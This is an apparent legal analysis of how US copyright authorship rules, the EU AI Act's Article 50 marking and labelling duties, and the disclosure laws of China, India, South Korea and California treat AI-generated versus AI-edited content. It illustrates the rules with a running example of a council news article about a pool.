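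Examiners depend heavily on applicants to disclose AI use. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Office found out because the picture had become national news. Few AI-edited newsletters or product manuals will get that kind of coverage. The Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn* before discovering its Midjourney images. Some applicants revealed their AI use by naming a tool in the title or the acknowledgements.

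The registration figures also suggest that many people don't disclose their use of AI. By January 2025 the Office had registered "hundreds" of works containing AI material since issuing its guidance in March 2023. It receives about half a million applications a year, or roughly 900,000 over that period, so those works were at most about one application in a thousand. In January 2026 the Office told the Colorado court that it had registered "thousands", although the passage it cited supports only "hundreds". Even ten thousand would be less than 1% of the applications since March 2023. The newspaper study by Russell and colleagues, by contrast, found signs of AI writing in 9.1% of articles. The comparison is rough, because newspaper articles are not typical of what people register and many uses of AI are too minor to disclose, but it would take a lot of minor uses to explain the whole gap.

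Honest applicants have difficulties too, because the Office gives no number or percentage for *de minimis*. In Allen's case the AI image made up most of the picture, and the Office acknowledged that future cases may be closer. Under the 2023 guidance, an artist who edits an image in Photoshop remains its author, but edits made with Photoshop's AI features need separate analysis. Suppose a photographer uses one of those features to remove a tourist from a beach. This is a routine correction, and commenters told the Office that such removals should not affect copyright. But the software has to generate the sand and sea behind the tourist. The photographer must decide whether the generated part is expressive and whether there is enough to matter, and two sensible photographers could answer differently.

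For readers, the bigger problem is that the Office measures the amount of authorship, which is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. If an AI tool removes the word "not" from "The council voted not to close the pool", the edit is far too small to need excluding from a registration, yet it reverses what the sentence reports. An AI-generated decorative border might need excluding even though it misleads nobody.

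The resulting record is also brief. The Office does not want a detailed list of tools or the proportion of the work that each one produced. It accepts a short phrase, which is often enough to show courts and the public what a claimant owns. Many published works are never registered, because registration is optional and copyright exists without it.

### The rule in other countries

Most countries that have considered the question also require a human author, but they disagree about what counts as a sufficient contribution.

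In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held in Li v. Liu that a man who had made an image with the generator Stable Diffusion was its author and that Chinese copyright law protected it. According to the US Copyright Office's 2025 report, the court relied on his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments, which it thought reflected his personal expression. The ruling is not a binding precedent in China. The court and the Office both started from the requirement of human authorship, but the Office did not treat Allen's 624 rounds of prompting as authorship. It compared revising a prompt to rolling the dice again. Japanese guidelines take a middle course and list the number of attempts as one factor among several.

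Italy added the requirement of human authorship to its copyright statute through its AI law, Law 132 of 2025. The statute now protects works of human ingenuity, including those made with the help of AI, as long as they result from the author's own intellectual work. This settles a case like Thaler's, but in a case like Allen's a judge would still have to decide whether prompting counts as that kind of work.

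When a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work with no human author, section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author. Protection lasts 50 years from the year of making. It is unclear who made the arrangements when a resident pastes the council article into a chatbot and asks for a summary, since the resident supplied the article and the instruction and the company supplied everything else. When the UK Intellectual Property Office reviewed the rule in 2021 and 2022, no court had applied it to AI. The agency kept the rule because it could not tell whether repeal would help or harm innovation. The government reopened the question in a December 2024 consultation that listed repeal as an option.

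### Output that infringes but has no owner

An AI version of a work can infringe copyright even if nobody owns a copyright in the new version. Infringement depends on whether the defendant copied protected expression, which can be done by machine. But for someone to own the new version, a person must have added expression to it, and nobody does when the process is fully automatic.

Suppose a rival site has an AI restyle the council article and publishes the result without permission. If enough of the reporter's expression survives, the newspaper can sue the rival. If a third site then copies the restyled text, the rival has no copyright of its own to enforce. The newspaper can sue the third site too, because the reporter's expression is still in the copy.

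A rival site that used AI to restyle a newspaper's article probably could not defeat an infringement claim by arguing that the AI version has no author. The Copyright Office has noted that someone who edits a purely AI-made picture does not technically make a derivative work, because the picture is not a work of authorship. The site could argue by the same reasoning that its restyled article is not a "work" and so cannot be an infringing derivative work. But the newspaper could sue for copying instead, and the test of substantial similarity does not depend on who or what made the copy. In a July 2026 case described in Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, a freelance artist alleged that the publisher had used AI to make derivative book covers from his art. The judge dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown substantial similarity.

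American law already denies copyright to human adapters who use a work unlawfully, so the combination of infringement and no ownership is not entirely new either. The table shows who owns the *additions* in the United States.

| Status of the source | A person made the changes | An AI made all the changes |
|---|---|---|
| In copyright, owner agreed | That person | Nobody |
| In copyright, owner did not agree | Probably nobody | Nobody |
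| Out of copyright | That person | Nobody |

Authorship therefore makes the most difference in the lawful cases. If an editor modernises a Victorian novel in 2026 and dies in 2060, copyright protects the editor's additions until the end of 2130, but if an AI modernises it without human help, anybody can copy the new version as soon as it comes out.

The person who runs the AI can be sued for infringement yet own no copyright in the output. This may seem unfair, but liability protects someone else's expression, and a person can infringe it without adding any expression of their own for ownership to reward. Someone who photocopies a whole book, for example, can infringe its copyright without deserving a copyright in the photocopy.

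A stronger objection is that a publisher could pay to modernise and check a thousand old novels, only for a competitor to copy them all for free. Some people who wrote to the Office proposed a special right for AI output, perhaps with a shorter term. *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, from the Copyright Alliance, a group representing copyright owners, explains that the Office rejected the idea, reasoning that copyright exists to encourage human authors and that protecting machine output would undermine them. This reply works well for the newspaper, which can still enforce its rights in the original article, but less well for the publisher of old novels. The publisher could claim any creative rewriting by its editors, but checking a text for errors is labour, and American law does not protect labour alone.

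Other critics think the Office underestimates how much control users have. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that someone who instructs an AI in enough detail for the output to reflect their original conception should count as its author. The Kernochan Center, a copyright research centre at Columbia Law School, made a similar point about users who supply a starting work. A source text constrains the output far more than a prompt could, but that constraint comes from whoever wrote the source. It therefore does little to make a user the author of a transformed version of someone else's article. Users who feed in their own article have a good claim to what survives of it, but they already owned that material.

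One objection is that the rule rewards people for hiding their use of AI. A writer who admits that a chatbot rewrote the middle chapters gives up any claim to the chatbot's wording, while one who says nothing gets a registration for the whole book, which a court will presume valid until somebody proves otherwise. The Office can cancel the registration, and a court can disregard it, but only if they learn about the AI use. Because people can publish without registering, many writers don't face this penalty.

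## How does the EU separate generated, manipulated and edited content?

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure when an AI system has made or changed certain content, regardless of who owns the copyright. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, places one duty on the company that supplies the AI system and another on the organisation that uses it. Light editing is exempt. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft Guidelines on how much editing counts as light. By July, it had reversed several of its answers.

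### Marking and labelling

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that produce audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, such as with a watermark hidden in the pixels or metadata attached to the file. Under the final Guidelines, an annex to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), providers must also offer a way to detect the marks. They do not have to record where the content came from or what happened to it along the way, which limits the mark's use for crediting sources.

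Article 50(4) requires deployers, such as a newspaper that uses a chatbot, to label deep fakes and text that informs the public on matters of public interest. People must be able to see or hear the label without tools, so the newspaper can't rely on the invisible mark that the provider embedded. The labelling duty doesn't cover other content, such as an AI-written fantasy novel, which needs only the provider's mark.

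The newspaper is the deployer, not the journalist who typed the prompt. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers, and neither are platforms that only host what others have made. A newspaper outside the EU can be a deployer if it foresees that people in the EU will see the output. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized businesses, whichever is lower).

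### Dates and legal status

The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 but explained in the covering note that it would formally adopt them once all the translations were ready, and that they would apply only from then. The Act's own duties began on 2 August, so companies had to comply with the Act for about three months before the Guidelines formally took effect.

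The European Commission seems to have adopted its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in early November. Their web page, last updated on 5 November, offers the text in 23 languages. The Official Journal published the Guidelines on 12 November as C/2026/6005, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), a notice from a documentation centre at the University of Valencia.

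Under the AI Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. That period has ended. Deployers got no extension. A newspaper that generated a public-interest text in July and published it in August had to label it, but a deep fake made in July needs no label.

### Generated and manipulated content

In paragraphs 58 and 59 of the July text, the Commission describes generation as an AI system producing synthetic material, such as a song from a prompt. Manipulation means the system alters existing content, whether a person or a machine made it. This division is close to the one between generated and transformed content, except that transformed content also includes the light edits that the EU exempts.

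The distinction between generated and manipulated content makes no difference to a provider, because Article 50(2) imposes the same duty for both. Nobody has to decide whether the council article in a novelist's style is a manipulated version of the reporter's text or a new text generated from it, which is helpful because a language model writes every word in either case. The Commission itself uses the terms loosely. It calls summaries and translations "AI-generated", although both start from existing content and its own definition would arguably make them manipulated.

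A human-written article with one AI-written paragraph includes synthetic content, and the AI system's provider must mark what the system produced. The marking duty therefore depends on whether the system manipulated the content or merely edited it.

Some output falls outside the marking duty altogether. Paragraphs 64 to 68 exclude:

- playlists and recommendations, which only select or arrange existing items;
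- readings from sensors, smart meters and GPS devices;
- very short output, such as single words, image captions and button labels;
- source code, including the comments written in it;
- messages between machines that no person sees;
- intermediate material in film, game or advertising production, where only the final output needs a mark.

The July text also excludes internal systems that extract and structure data "but do not summarise it". A newsroom tool's output needs no mark if the tool copies the 6–5 vote on the pool into a spreadsheet, but needs one if the tool writes two sentences about the vote.

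In paragraph 67, the Commission justifies these exclusions by the purpose of the duty, which is to help people recognise AI content and avoid deception. This justification works for sensor readings but less well for captions, because a false caption under a news photograph can mislead readers as badly as a false sentence in the article. The caption exemption seems to rest on length, and perhaps on the difficulty of watermarking such short text.

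### Standard editing and substantial alteration

Article 50(2) exempts AI systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" and those that do not substantially change the input data "provided by the deployer" or its meaning. It also has an exception concerning criminal investigations.

Paragraph 90 defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating new content. The Commission gives small edits for grammar, readability, quality and format as examples. Editing is no longer standard when it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". Under paragraph 91, an alteration is substantial if the system has significantly manipulated the input or its meaning. Meaning, style and intent are among the factors to consider, and each case needs its own assessment.

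"Generating new content" must refer to new substance, not just new words. A language model that corrects an article's grammar usually writes the whole article out again, and grammar correction is the Commission's leading example of an exempt edit. Neither paragraph specifies whose intent counts.

Because of the "or", a change of style should be enough to lose the exemption. Take three AI versions of the sentence "The council voted 6–5 to closed the Mill Road pool":

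1. "The council voted 6–5 to close the Mill Road pool."
2. "By a single wretched vote, the council condemned the Mill Road pool."
3. "The council voted 6–5 to keep the Mill Road pool."

Sentence 1 is exempt. Sentence 3 needs a mark, however small the edit, because it reverses the meaning. Sentence 2 reports roughly the same event in another style, which seems to go beyond standard editing under paragraph 90. But in the Commission's list of examples, rewriting needs a mark when it changes "style, structure and meaning". Because the list uses "and" rather than "or", a provider could argue that sentence 2 needs no mark, since it keeps the original meaning. The definition is probably the better guide, since the list only illustrates it.

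Read literally, the exception for insubstantial alterations covers only input data "provided by the deployer". It would exclude an article that a chatbot finds on the web and lightly edits, because no deployer provided it, and a letter that a private person corrects, because that person isn't a deployer. The standard-editing exception might still cover both. It would be odd if a spell-checked letter needed a mark only because its author wasn't writing for work, and in paragraph 92 the Commission refers to "input data" without specifying who supplied it.

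Paragraph 92 also clarifies that the exemption applies to individual outputs, not whole systems. A provider must mark a chatbot's summaries but may leave its spelling corrections unmarked, which requires telling the two apart. That is hard when the user types "tidy this up" and the model determines how much to change. Marking everything would be simpler, but a detector could then misleadingly report a spell-checked essay as AI content. The Commission's reliability standard requires providers to distinguish AI content accurately from other content.

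### What changed between May and July

The European Commission published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) on 8 May and accepted public comments until 3 June, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU rules seek to expose AI interactions from August 2026*. The Commission approved the final text less than seven weeks later. It kept the definitions of standard editing and substantial alteration almost word for word, moving them from paragraphs 84 and 85 to 90 and 91. The two texts differ in their examples. In the table, "mark" means the provider must mark the output, and the middle column comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*.

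| What the AI does | May 2026 draft | July 2026 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Translates a text | Mark | Exempt |
| Turns a black-and-white picture into colour | Mark | Exempt |
| Blurs or pixelates faces | Mark | Exempt |
| Deletes or obscures a background | Mark | Exempt |
| Summarises a text | Mark | Mark |
| Alters a person's body shape or skin colour | Mark | Mark |
| Adds or removes objects in a picture | Mark | Mark if this changes meaning and substance |
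| Makes extreme changes to light or colour | Mark | Mark if these change meaning, intent and messaging |
| Paraphrases or rewrites a text | Not listed | Mark if this changes style, structure and meaning |
| Speaks in a specific person's voice | Not listed | Mark |
| Makes minor stylistic improvements | Not listed | Exempt |
| Transcribes a conversation | Not listed | Exempt |

In May the Commission concluded that the first four edits needed marks, but in July it applied practically the same test and concluded that they did not. The wording "meaning, style or intent" evidently doesn't settle such cases on its own, and providers will probably pay more attention to the lists than to the definitions.

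The Commission did not give its reasons when it published the new lists. It said only that comments on the draft had informed the final text, and it added "proportionate" to its description of how companies should comply. Proportionality would explain the exemption for blurred faces fairly well, because blurring protects the people in the picture and no viewer mistakes a blur for a real face. The colour exemption is harder to defend this way, because viewers can easily mistake invented colours for recorded ones.

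The Commission's May version mostly listed operations, so adding an object to a photograph always required a mark. The July version made the rules for many edits depend on their effect, which fits the Commission's definitions better. But it exempted translation, colouring and the obscuring of backgrounds whatever their effect, even though an exempt operation can change what a picture means.

Suppose a photograph shows the mayor outside the pool with forty protesters behind her, and a press officer has an AI system delete the background. The list of exempt edits includes "deleting and obscuring backgrounds", but the list of edits that need a mark includes removing people in a way that changes the meaning. This edit should need a mark, because the exempt list is meant to cover only standard editing and minor alterations, but the press officer could point to the wording of the exemption. Colouring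 an old portrait raises a similar conflict, because the tool has to choose the sitter's skin colour, and altering a person's skin colour requires a mark.

### When an edited picture becomes a deep fake

Under Article 3(60) of the Act, a deep fake is a picture, video or sound recording that AI has generated or manipulated. It must resemble "existing" people, animals, things, places or events, and a person must be able to wrongly take it for authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented person can qualify, but a picture of an elephant driving a car cannot. The definition does not require the deployer to intend to deceive anyone.

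Under paragraph 116, a picture or recording may not be a deep fake if AI alters only insignificant aspects of it, because such changes hardly affect anyone's judgement of whether the content is authentic. Examples are lighting adjustments, noise reduction, cosmetic enhancements and removing a passer-by from the background. A car advertisement can put a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape as long as this is unlikely to mislead people about the car.

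The Commission is stricter about journalism, though less so than in May. The draft stated that substantive AI editing of background details in news pictures "likely negatively affects" their authenticity and truthfulness. In the July text, such editing "may" do so if it is substantial and goes beyond standard technical and editorial practice. The July text also adds the passer-by to the list of harmless examples.

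The deep-fake test concerns what the audience believes, so its result can differ from that of the marking test. An AI-made cartoon of a historical photograph changes the style completely and presumably needs a mark, but the Commission says it is not a deep fake. Conversely, a news site that deletes the background of a photograph might fall under the marking exemptions but still have to label the picture for its readers. This is strange, because the marking duty was meant to be the wider of the two.

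Deep fakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. If a piece is both creative and informative, the ordinary labelling rule applies.

### Human review of text

Text cannot be a deep fake, but the labelling duty covers AI-generated or manipulated text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. One of the Commission's examples is almost identical to the summary of the pool story. In it, a newspaper's website carries an AI-generated summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. A resident who asks a chatbot for a summary of the news hasn't published anything, so neither the resident nor the newspaper has to label the summary.

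A publisher can avoid the label by meeting two conditions, which paragraphs 133 to 138 explain:

- The text has undergone human review or editorial control. A reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, with fact-checking as a minimum. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and exercises it in practice.
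- A person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the publication. The publisher should make that person's or organisation's identity and contact details easy to find, though naming a function, such as "the managing editor", is enough.

Checking the spelling, having an editorial policy, or approving a text without engaging with it does not count as review. The Commission tightened these conditions in July while it was relaxing the rules on marking. It added a minimum of fact-checking, a statement that automated review does not count, and paragraph 136, under which a publisher loses the exception if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. For example, if an editor approves an article and an AI system then rewrites it for the mobile site, the new version needs either a second review or a label.

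This exception applies equally to generated and manipulated content. A newspaper can publish an article that an AI wrote from a one-line prompt, without a label, if an editor has checked the facts and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. It can lose the exception for an AI-edited version of its own reporter's work if it does not meet these conditions. The provider's mark stays in both cases because human review does not affect Article 50(2).

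The argument for the exception is that readers of a reviewed article can hold somebody responsible for it, as with any other article. That person can be wrong, but so can the editor of a newspaper written entirely by humans. The argument against it is that some readers want to know about the AI use itself. Russell and colleagues found that few of the AI-flagged American newspaper articles they checked by hand disclosed it. Had those articles appeared in the EU, the rule might not have led to many more labels, because a newspaper whose editors had properly reviewed them could lawfully have published them without one.

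### The six versions under Article 50

Suppose that the newspaper itself publishes each version of the council article on its website.

| Version | Must the provider mark it? | Must the newspaper label it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Corrected copy | No | Probably not |
| (b) Translation | No | Unsettled if nobody reviewed it |
| (c) Summary | Yes | Yes, unless reviewed |
| (d) Novelist's style | Yes | Yes, unless reviewed |
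| (e) Dubbed audio | Yes, because of the cloned voice | Probably, as a deep fake, even if reviewed |
| (f) New article | Yes | Yes, unless reviewed |

"Reviewed" here also means that someone holds editorial responsibility. The entries for (a) and (b) are uncertain because Article 50(4) has no standard-editing exception of its own, and because the Commission lists a human-reviewed translation among the texts that need no label, which implies that an unreviewed one might need one.

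The dubbed version resembles the Commission's example of a podcast that clones its regular presenters' voices. The reporter wrote the original words but never spoke them in Spanish, and listeners would naturally assume otherwise.

Copyright law classifies the same versions very differently from Article 50. A translation is the standard example of a derivative work, but the provider does not have to mark it. The provider does have to mark a 60-word news summary, even though anyone is probably free to publish it. The dubbed version is a derivative work because it is a translation, but Article 50 applies to it because of the voice.

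### The Code of Practice and its abandoned categories

While the Commission was working on the Guidelines, independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice with practical steps for marking and labelling. If the Commission judges a code adequate, regulators focus on whether the companies that signed it follow it. Other companies have to show by other means that they comply with the law, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in July that the Commission had judged the Code adequate.

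The first draft, from December 2025, came closer than the Guidelines do to the distinction between generated and transformed content. It had two categories for deployers to use:

- "Fully AI-generated" content was content that a system produced without any authentic human-made input, such as a picture or an article from a prompt, as the law firm Ashurst explained.
- "AI-assisted" content combined human and AI involvement. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), another law firm's summary, it included replacing a face or voice and "seemingly small AI-alterations", such as colour adjustments that change the meaning by altering someone's skin tone.

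The new article (f) would have belonged in the first category and the other five versions presumably in the second, if they needed a label at all. The categories were meant to show audiences how much the AI had done, according to MediaLaws' *EU publishes the first draft of Code of Practice*. The drafters also planned an interactive EU-wide icon that, according to CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content*, could show which elements of an item AI had generated or altered.

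The drafters "completely removed" the taxonomy from the second draft, published on 5 March 2026, while simplifying the commitments for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). They left the interactive icon to a future task force, which signatories could choose whether to support. Article 50(4) may partly explain why they removed the taxonomy. It requires deployers to disclose that content "has been artificially generated or manipulated", and a single notice does that without specifying which. Choosing between two categories would have forced deployers to make a distinction that the Act does not require, and they might have got it wrong.

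The "AI-assisted" category was also broad. It would have grouped a portrait with an altered skin tone with a video with a replaced face, so readers could not have told from the label whether a change was slight or serious.

The final Code, published on 10 June 2026, keeps some of the distinction in its icons. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* describes versions for fully AI-generated content and for partly modified content, plus a basic AI marker that publishers can adapt with their own text. Signatories can use the EU icon or equivalent labels, and spoken disclaimers for audio, according to Jones Day's *European Commission publishes final code of practice* (2026). A publisher can therefore tell readers that AI only modified an item, but also seems free to use the basic marker without saying whether AI generated or modified it. Even the icon for partly modified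 content does not show whether the AI changed the sky or somebody's face.

### Labels and copyright

In paragraph 128, the Commission states that labelling a deep fake does not "as such" affect whether copyright protects it. The May draft did not include this sentence. Under paragraph 121, Article 50(4)'s reference to artistic or satirical "works" does not imply anything about whether copyright protects them. A label does not excuse infringement either, since under paragraph 96 authorities should apply copyright law alone when deciding whether a labelled picture infringes copyright.

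A label could still matter as evidence. If a magazine labels an illustration with the icon for fully AI-generated content and later sues someone for copying it, the defendant will surely mention the icon. The magazine would then need to show what a person contributed, and the words "as such" allow that argument. The icon for partly modified content would help the defendant much less, so publishers have a reason to choose their icons carefully apart from informing readers.

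An editor who checks every fact in an AI-written article has done enough to publish it without a label, but checking facts does not count as authorship in the EU or the United States. The newspaper might therefore not own the copyright in the article, even though it is fully responsible for it.

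## How do China, India, South Korea and the United States draw the line?

Under the EU's rules, whether an AI edit needs a mark depends mainly on how it changed the content. China, India, South Korea and California also have disclosure rules in force, but each law defines its scope with a different verb and covers different media. An AI summary of the council article needs a label in South Korea and probably in China, but not in India or California, because their rules don't cover written text.

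### China

China's provisions on "deep synthesis" took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 23 defines deep synthesis as technology that uses generative or synthetic algorithms to produce text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, according to the English text on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. The first example is technology for "generating or editing text content", which includes text style conversion. *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology*, an overview by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, lists text-to-speech and voice conversion among the examples for speech. The examples for pictures include face swapping, image enhancement and image restoration.

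The provisions therefore expressly cover both the council article rewritten in a novelist's style (d) and the new article generated from a one-line prompt (f). As under the EU's marking duty, it does not matter whether restyling counts as editing or as writing a new text.

Article 16 requires providers to add an unobtrusive marker to anything their services generate or edit. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label, but only if the service might confuse or mislead the public and belongs to one of these types:

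- chatbots, writing tools and similar services that imitate a person in generating or editing text;
- services that generate or imitate voices, or edit them in a way that significantly changes someone's identifying features;
- services that do the same to faces and bodies in pictures and video;
- immersive, realistic virtual scenes;
- any other service that generates content or significantly alters it.

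Providers of all other deep synthesis services must offer a labelling function and tell users about it.

Edits to voices and faces need a visible label only if they are significant, but the entry for text has no such threshold. A writing tool that corrects the grammar of the council article seems to fall under that entry however little it changes. The provider's best argument would be that correcting two verbs misleads nobody. *China's New Law Limits AI-Generated Media*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the label as required for media that might lead the public to believe false information. The Chinese wording is closer to "confuse or misidentify", so it could also cover an accurate summary that readers take for a journalist's work.

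The Chinese government added detailed labelling rules in 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which three other agencies also signed, took effect on 1 September 2025. They distinguish visible labels, which users can clearly perceive, from embedded labels, which providers place in the file's data. Visible labels are mandatory for the services listed in Article 17, and Article 16 is the basis for embedded labels. A visible label can be a few words or a symbol at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle of a text, or a spoken notice or distinctive rhythm in audio. A mandatory national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect on the same day and sets out the formats with examples.

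The definition in China's deep synthesis provisions refers to "generating or editing", but Article 3 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2025 measures defines the content to be labelled as material that AI has "generated or synthesised" and does not mention editing. A provider could therefore argue that a text AI has only lightly corrected falls outside the measures. The argument is probably weak, because the labelling duties refer back to Articles 16 and 17 of the earlier provisions, which do cover editing.

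China also places duties on more parties than the other three countries do. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) lists duties for platforms that distribute content as well as for services that generate it. Users who post AI-made content on a platform must declare it. Under Article 18 of the deep synthesis provisions (also on CYRILLA), nobody may use technical means to delete, alter or conceal the labels.

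### India

India amended its existing regulations for intermediaries, the companies that host or pass on other people's content. The government notified the amendments on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They concern "synthetically generated information", described as audio, visual or audio-visual content "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource" (quoted in Business Today, *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns*, 2026).

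Those four verbs cover almost anything that software can do to a recording. The second half of the definition is much narrower, because the content must appear real and must show a person or event in a way that people would probably find indistinguishable from a real one. A realistic picture of protesters who never came to the pool meets this test, whether a system made the whole picture from a prompt or added the protesters to a photograph, but a cartoon of the pool does not. The definition is close to the EU's definition of a deep fake, which also leaves out text.

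India's rules exclude three groups of activities, according to Mondaq's *India's 2026 IT Rules on Synthetic Media*: routine or good-faith editing and technical processing; preparing documents and educational or research materials; and improving accessibility, clarity and discoverability. The legal news site Bar and Bench also mentions transcription and translation in *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content*. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* gives formatting and colour adjustment as examples of technical corrections.

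According to Mondaq, the exclusions apply to people who act in good faith and do not intend to create false or misleading records, so a person's purpose can decide whether an edit counts. Brightening a photograph so that readers can see the mayor's face is outside the rules, but using the same setting to make an evening protest look like a midday one may be inside them. However, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), the duty to label falls on intermediaries that offer tools for creating or spreading such content. Such a company can see the instruction to brighten a picture but usually not the reason for it. Its safe course is to label any realistic output, which would make the good-faith exclusion less useful to honest editors.

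The translation exclusion covers only tools that make a recording easier to understand without generating or altering any material part of it. Translated subtitles under a video of the council meeting should qualify. The dubbed article (e) is more doubtful, because the system generates the whole Spanish soundtrack and listeners would mistake the cloned voice for the reporter's own.

### South Korea

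South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The legal publisher Chambers lists three transparency duties for AI businesses, which must tell users in advance that a service uses generative or high-impact AI, label generative AI output as such, and give clear notice of virtual content that people can hardly distinguish from reality.

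The labelling duty uses only one verb, "generated", and applies to text. The Act has no separate category for altered content, and its labelling provision does not exempt standard editing. Read literally, the duty would cover the grammar-corrected article (a), since the model generated every word of it. The EU avoids this result by exempting standard editing. In South Korea, a provider that wants to leave the corrected copy unlabelled has to argue that "generated" means new substance, not just new output.

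South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT revised its guidelines on the transparency duty on 27 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations*. Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reports that companies have some flexibility in how they label output that stays inside their own service but must mark it clearly when it leaves. For deepfakes and other content that could cause serious social confusion, people must be able to recognise the label themselves. These distinctions concern the risk to the audience, and a provider can apply them without measuring how much of the source remains in the output.

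The Act binds only companies that provide AI. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on the Act and the content industry, gives OpenAI and the Korean company Naver as examples of AI developers. Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on AI models, is an example of a business that builds services on other companies' AI. Anyone who only uses AI output in their own work, such as a studio that makes a video with OpenAI's Sora, is a "user" and has no labelling duty.

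A Korean newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label, even if no editor has read it. In the EU, the newspaper would be a deployer and would have to either label the article or review it properly. But if the Korean newspaper put a "summarise this article" button on its website, it would be offering readers an AI service and would probably have to label the summaries.

### California

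The most detailed American rules are in the California AI Transparency Act. The California Legislature passed it in 2024, and *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) later moved its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Another bill, SB 1000, then rewrote much of the Act and took effect on 30 September 2026.

The earlier text, which Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* reproduces, required providers to put a hidden disclosure in any image, video or audio that their systems "created". For content that their systems "created or altered", providers had to offer users a visible label. An AI-altered photograph could therefore carry neither a hidden disclosure nor a visible label if the user declined the label.

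SB 1000 requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in image, video and audio content "created or altered, except by minor modification" (full text at CalMatters, 2026). The disclosure must name the provider and the system, give the date and time, include a unique identifier, and record "whether the GenAI system created or altered the content". The sensible reading of that last phrase is that the provider must record which of the two happened. If the provider only had to record that AI was involved, the entry would be the same for every item that carries the disclosure. Neither the EU's Article 50 nor the laws of China, India and South Korea require providers to record this distinction.

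The statute defines neither "created" nor "altered". A workable test would be whether the user supplied a particular picture or recording for the system to change. The provider can check that from its own records. Under this test, a restyled photograph would count as "altered" even if the model had regenerated every pixel. Dubbing is harder to classify. The system generates new speech, but it does so from a script and a sample of a real voice, so a provider could defend either label.

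The exemption is a list of eight operations: changes to brightness, contrast or colour; sharpening; saturating; file resizing; scaling; cropping; converting the file format; and denoising or removing background noise in audio. Their effect doesn't matter. Take the photograph of the mayor outside the pool with forty protesters behind her:

| AI edit | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts out the protesters by cropping | No disclosure | Probably a mark, because the meaning changes |
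| Deletes the protesters and fills the gap | Hidden disclosure | Mark |
| Changes the mayor's skin colour | Arguably no disclosure, as a change to colour | Mark |
| Blurs the protesters' faces | Hidden disclosure | No mark |

A provider can apply California's list automatically, because software can record which operation it ran, whereas assessing meaning requires judgement. The drawback is that cropping can mislead readers in the same way as deletion, but only deletion triggers the duty.

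Cropping can also damage an existing disclosure. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people document events on video, raised this in a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Josh Becker. Content Credentials, the leading type of provenance record, depend on the exact bytes of a file, so even a small crop breaks the link between the record and the file. WITNESS proposed that a system making a minor modification should add an updated disclosure that points back to the original, but the final text of the bill does not include this. Providers must still make their disclosures permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and a watermark in the pixels may survive a crop that breaks the metadata.

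SB 1000 also dropped the optional visible label. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the bill, Becker's reason is that visible labels suggest that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. China requires visible labels for many of the same services. Californians will instead depend on the free verification tools that providers must offer and on large platforms. From 1 January 2027, Assembly Bill 853 requires those platforms to show users reliable provenance data about AI content.

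The platform's duty covers content that AI "generated or substantially altered", while the provider's duty covers everything beyond a minor modification. If AI has blurred one face in a photograph, the provider must include a hidden disclosure, but a platform might decide that the alteration was not substantial and show no disclosure.

SB 1000 extended California's AI Transparency Act to many more companies by removing the threshold of one million monthly users (client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The Act now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that people in California can use. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people are exempt until 2029. A newspaper that only uses someone else's system has no duties under the Act.

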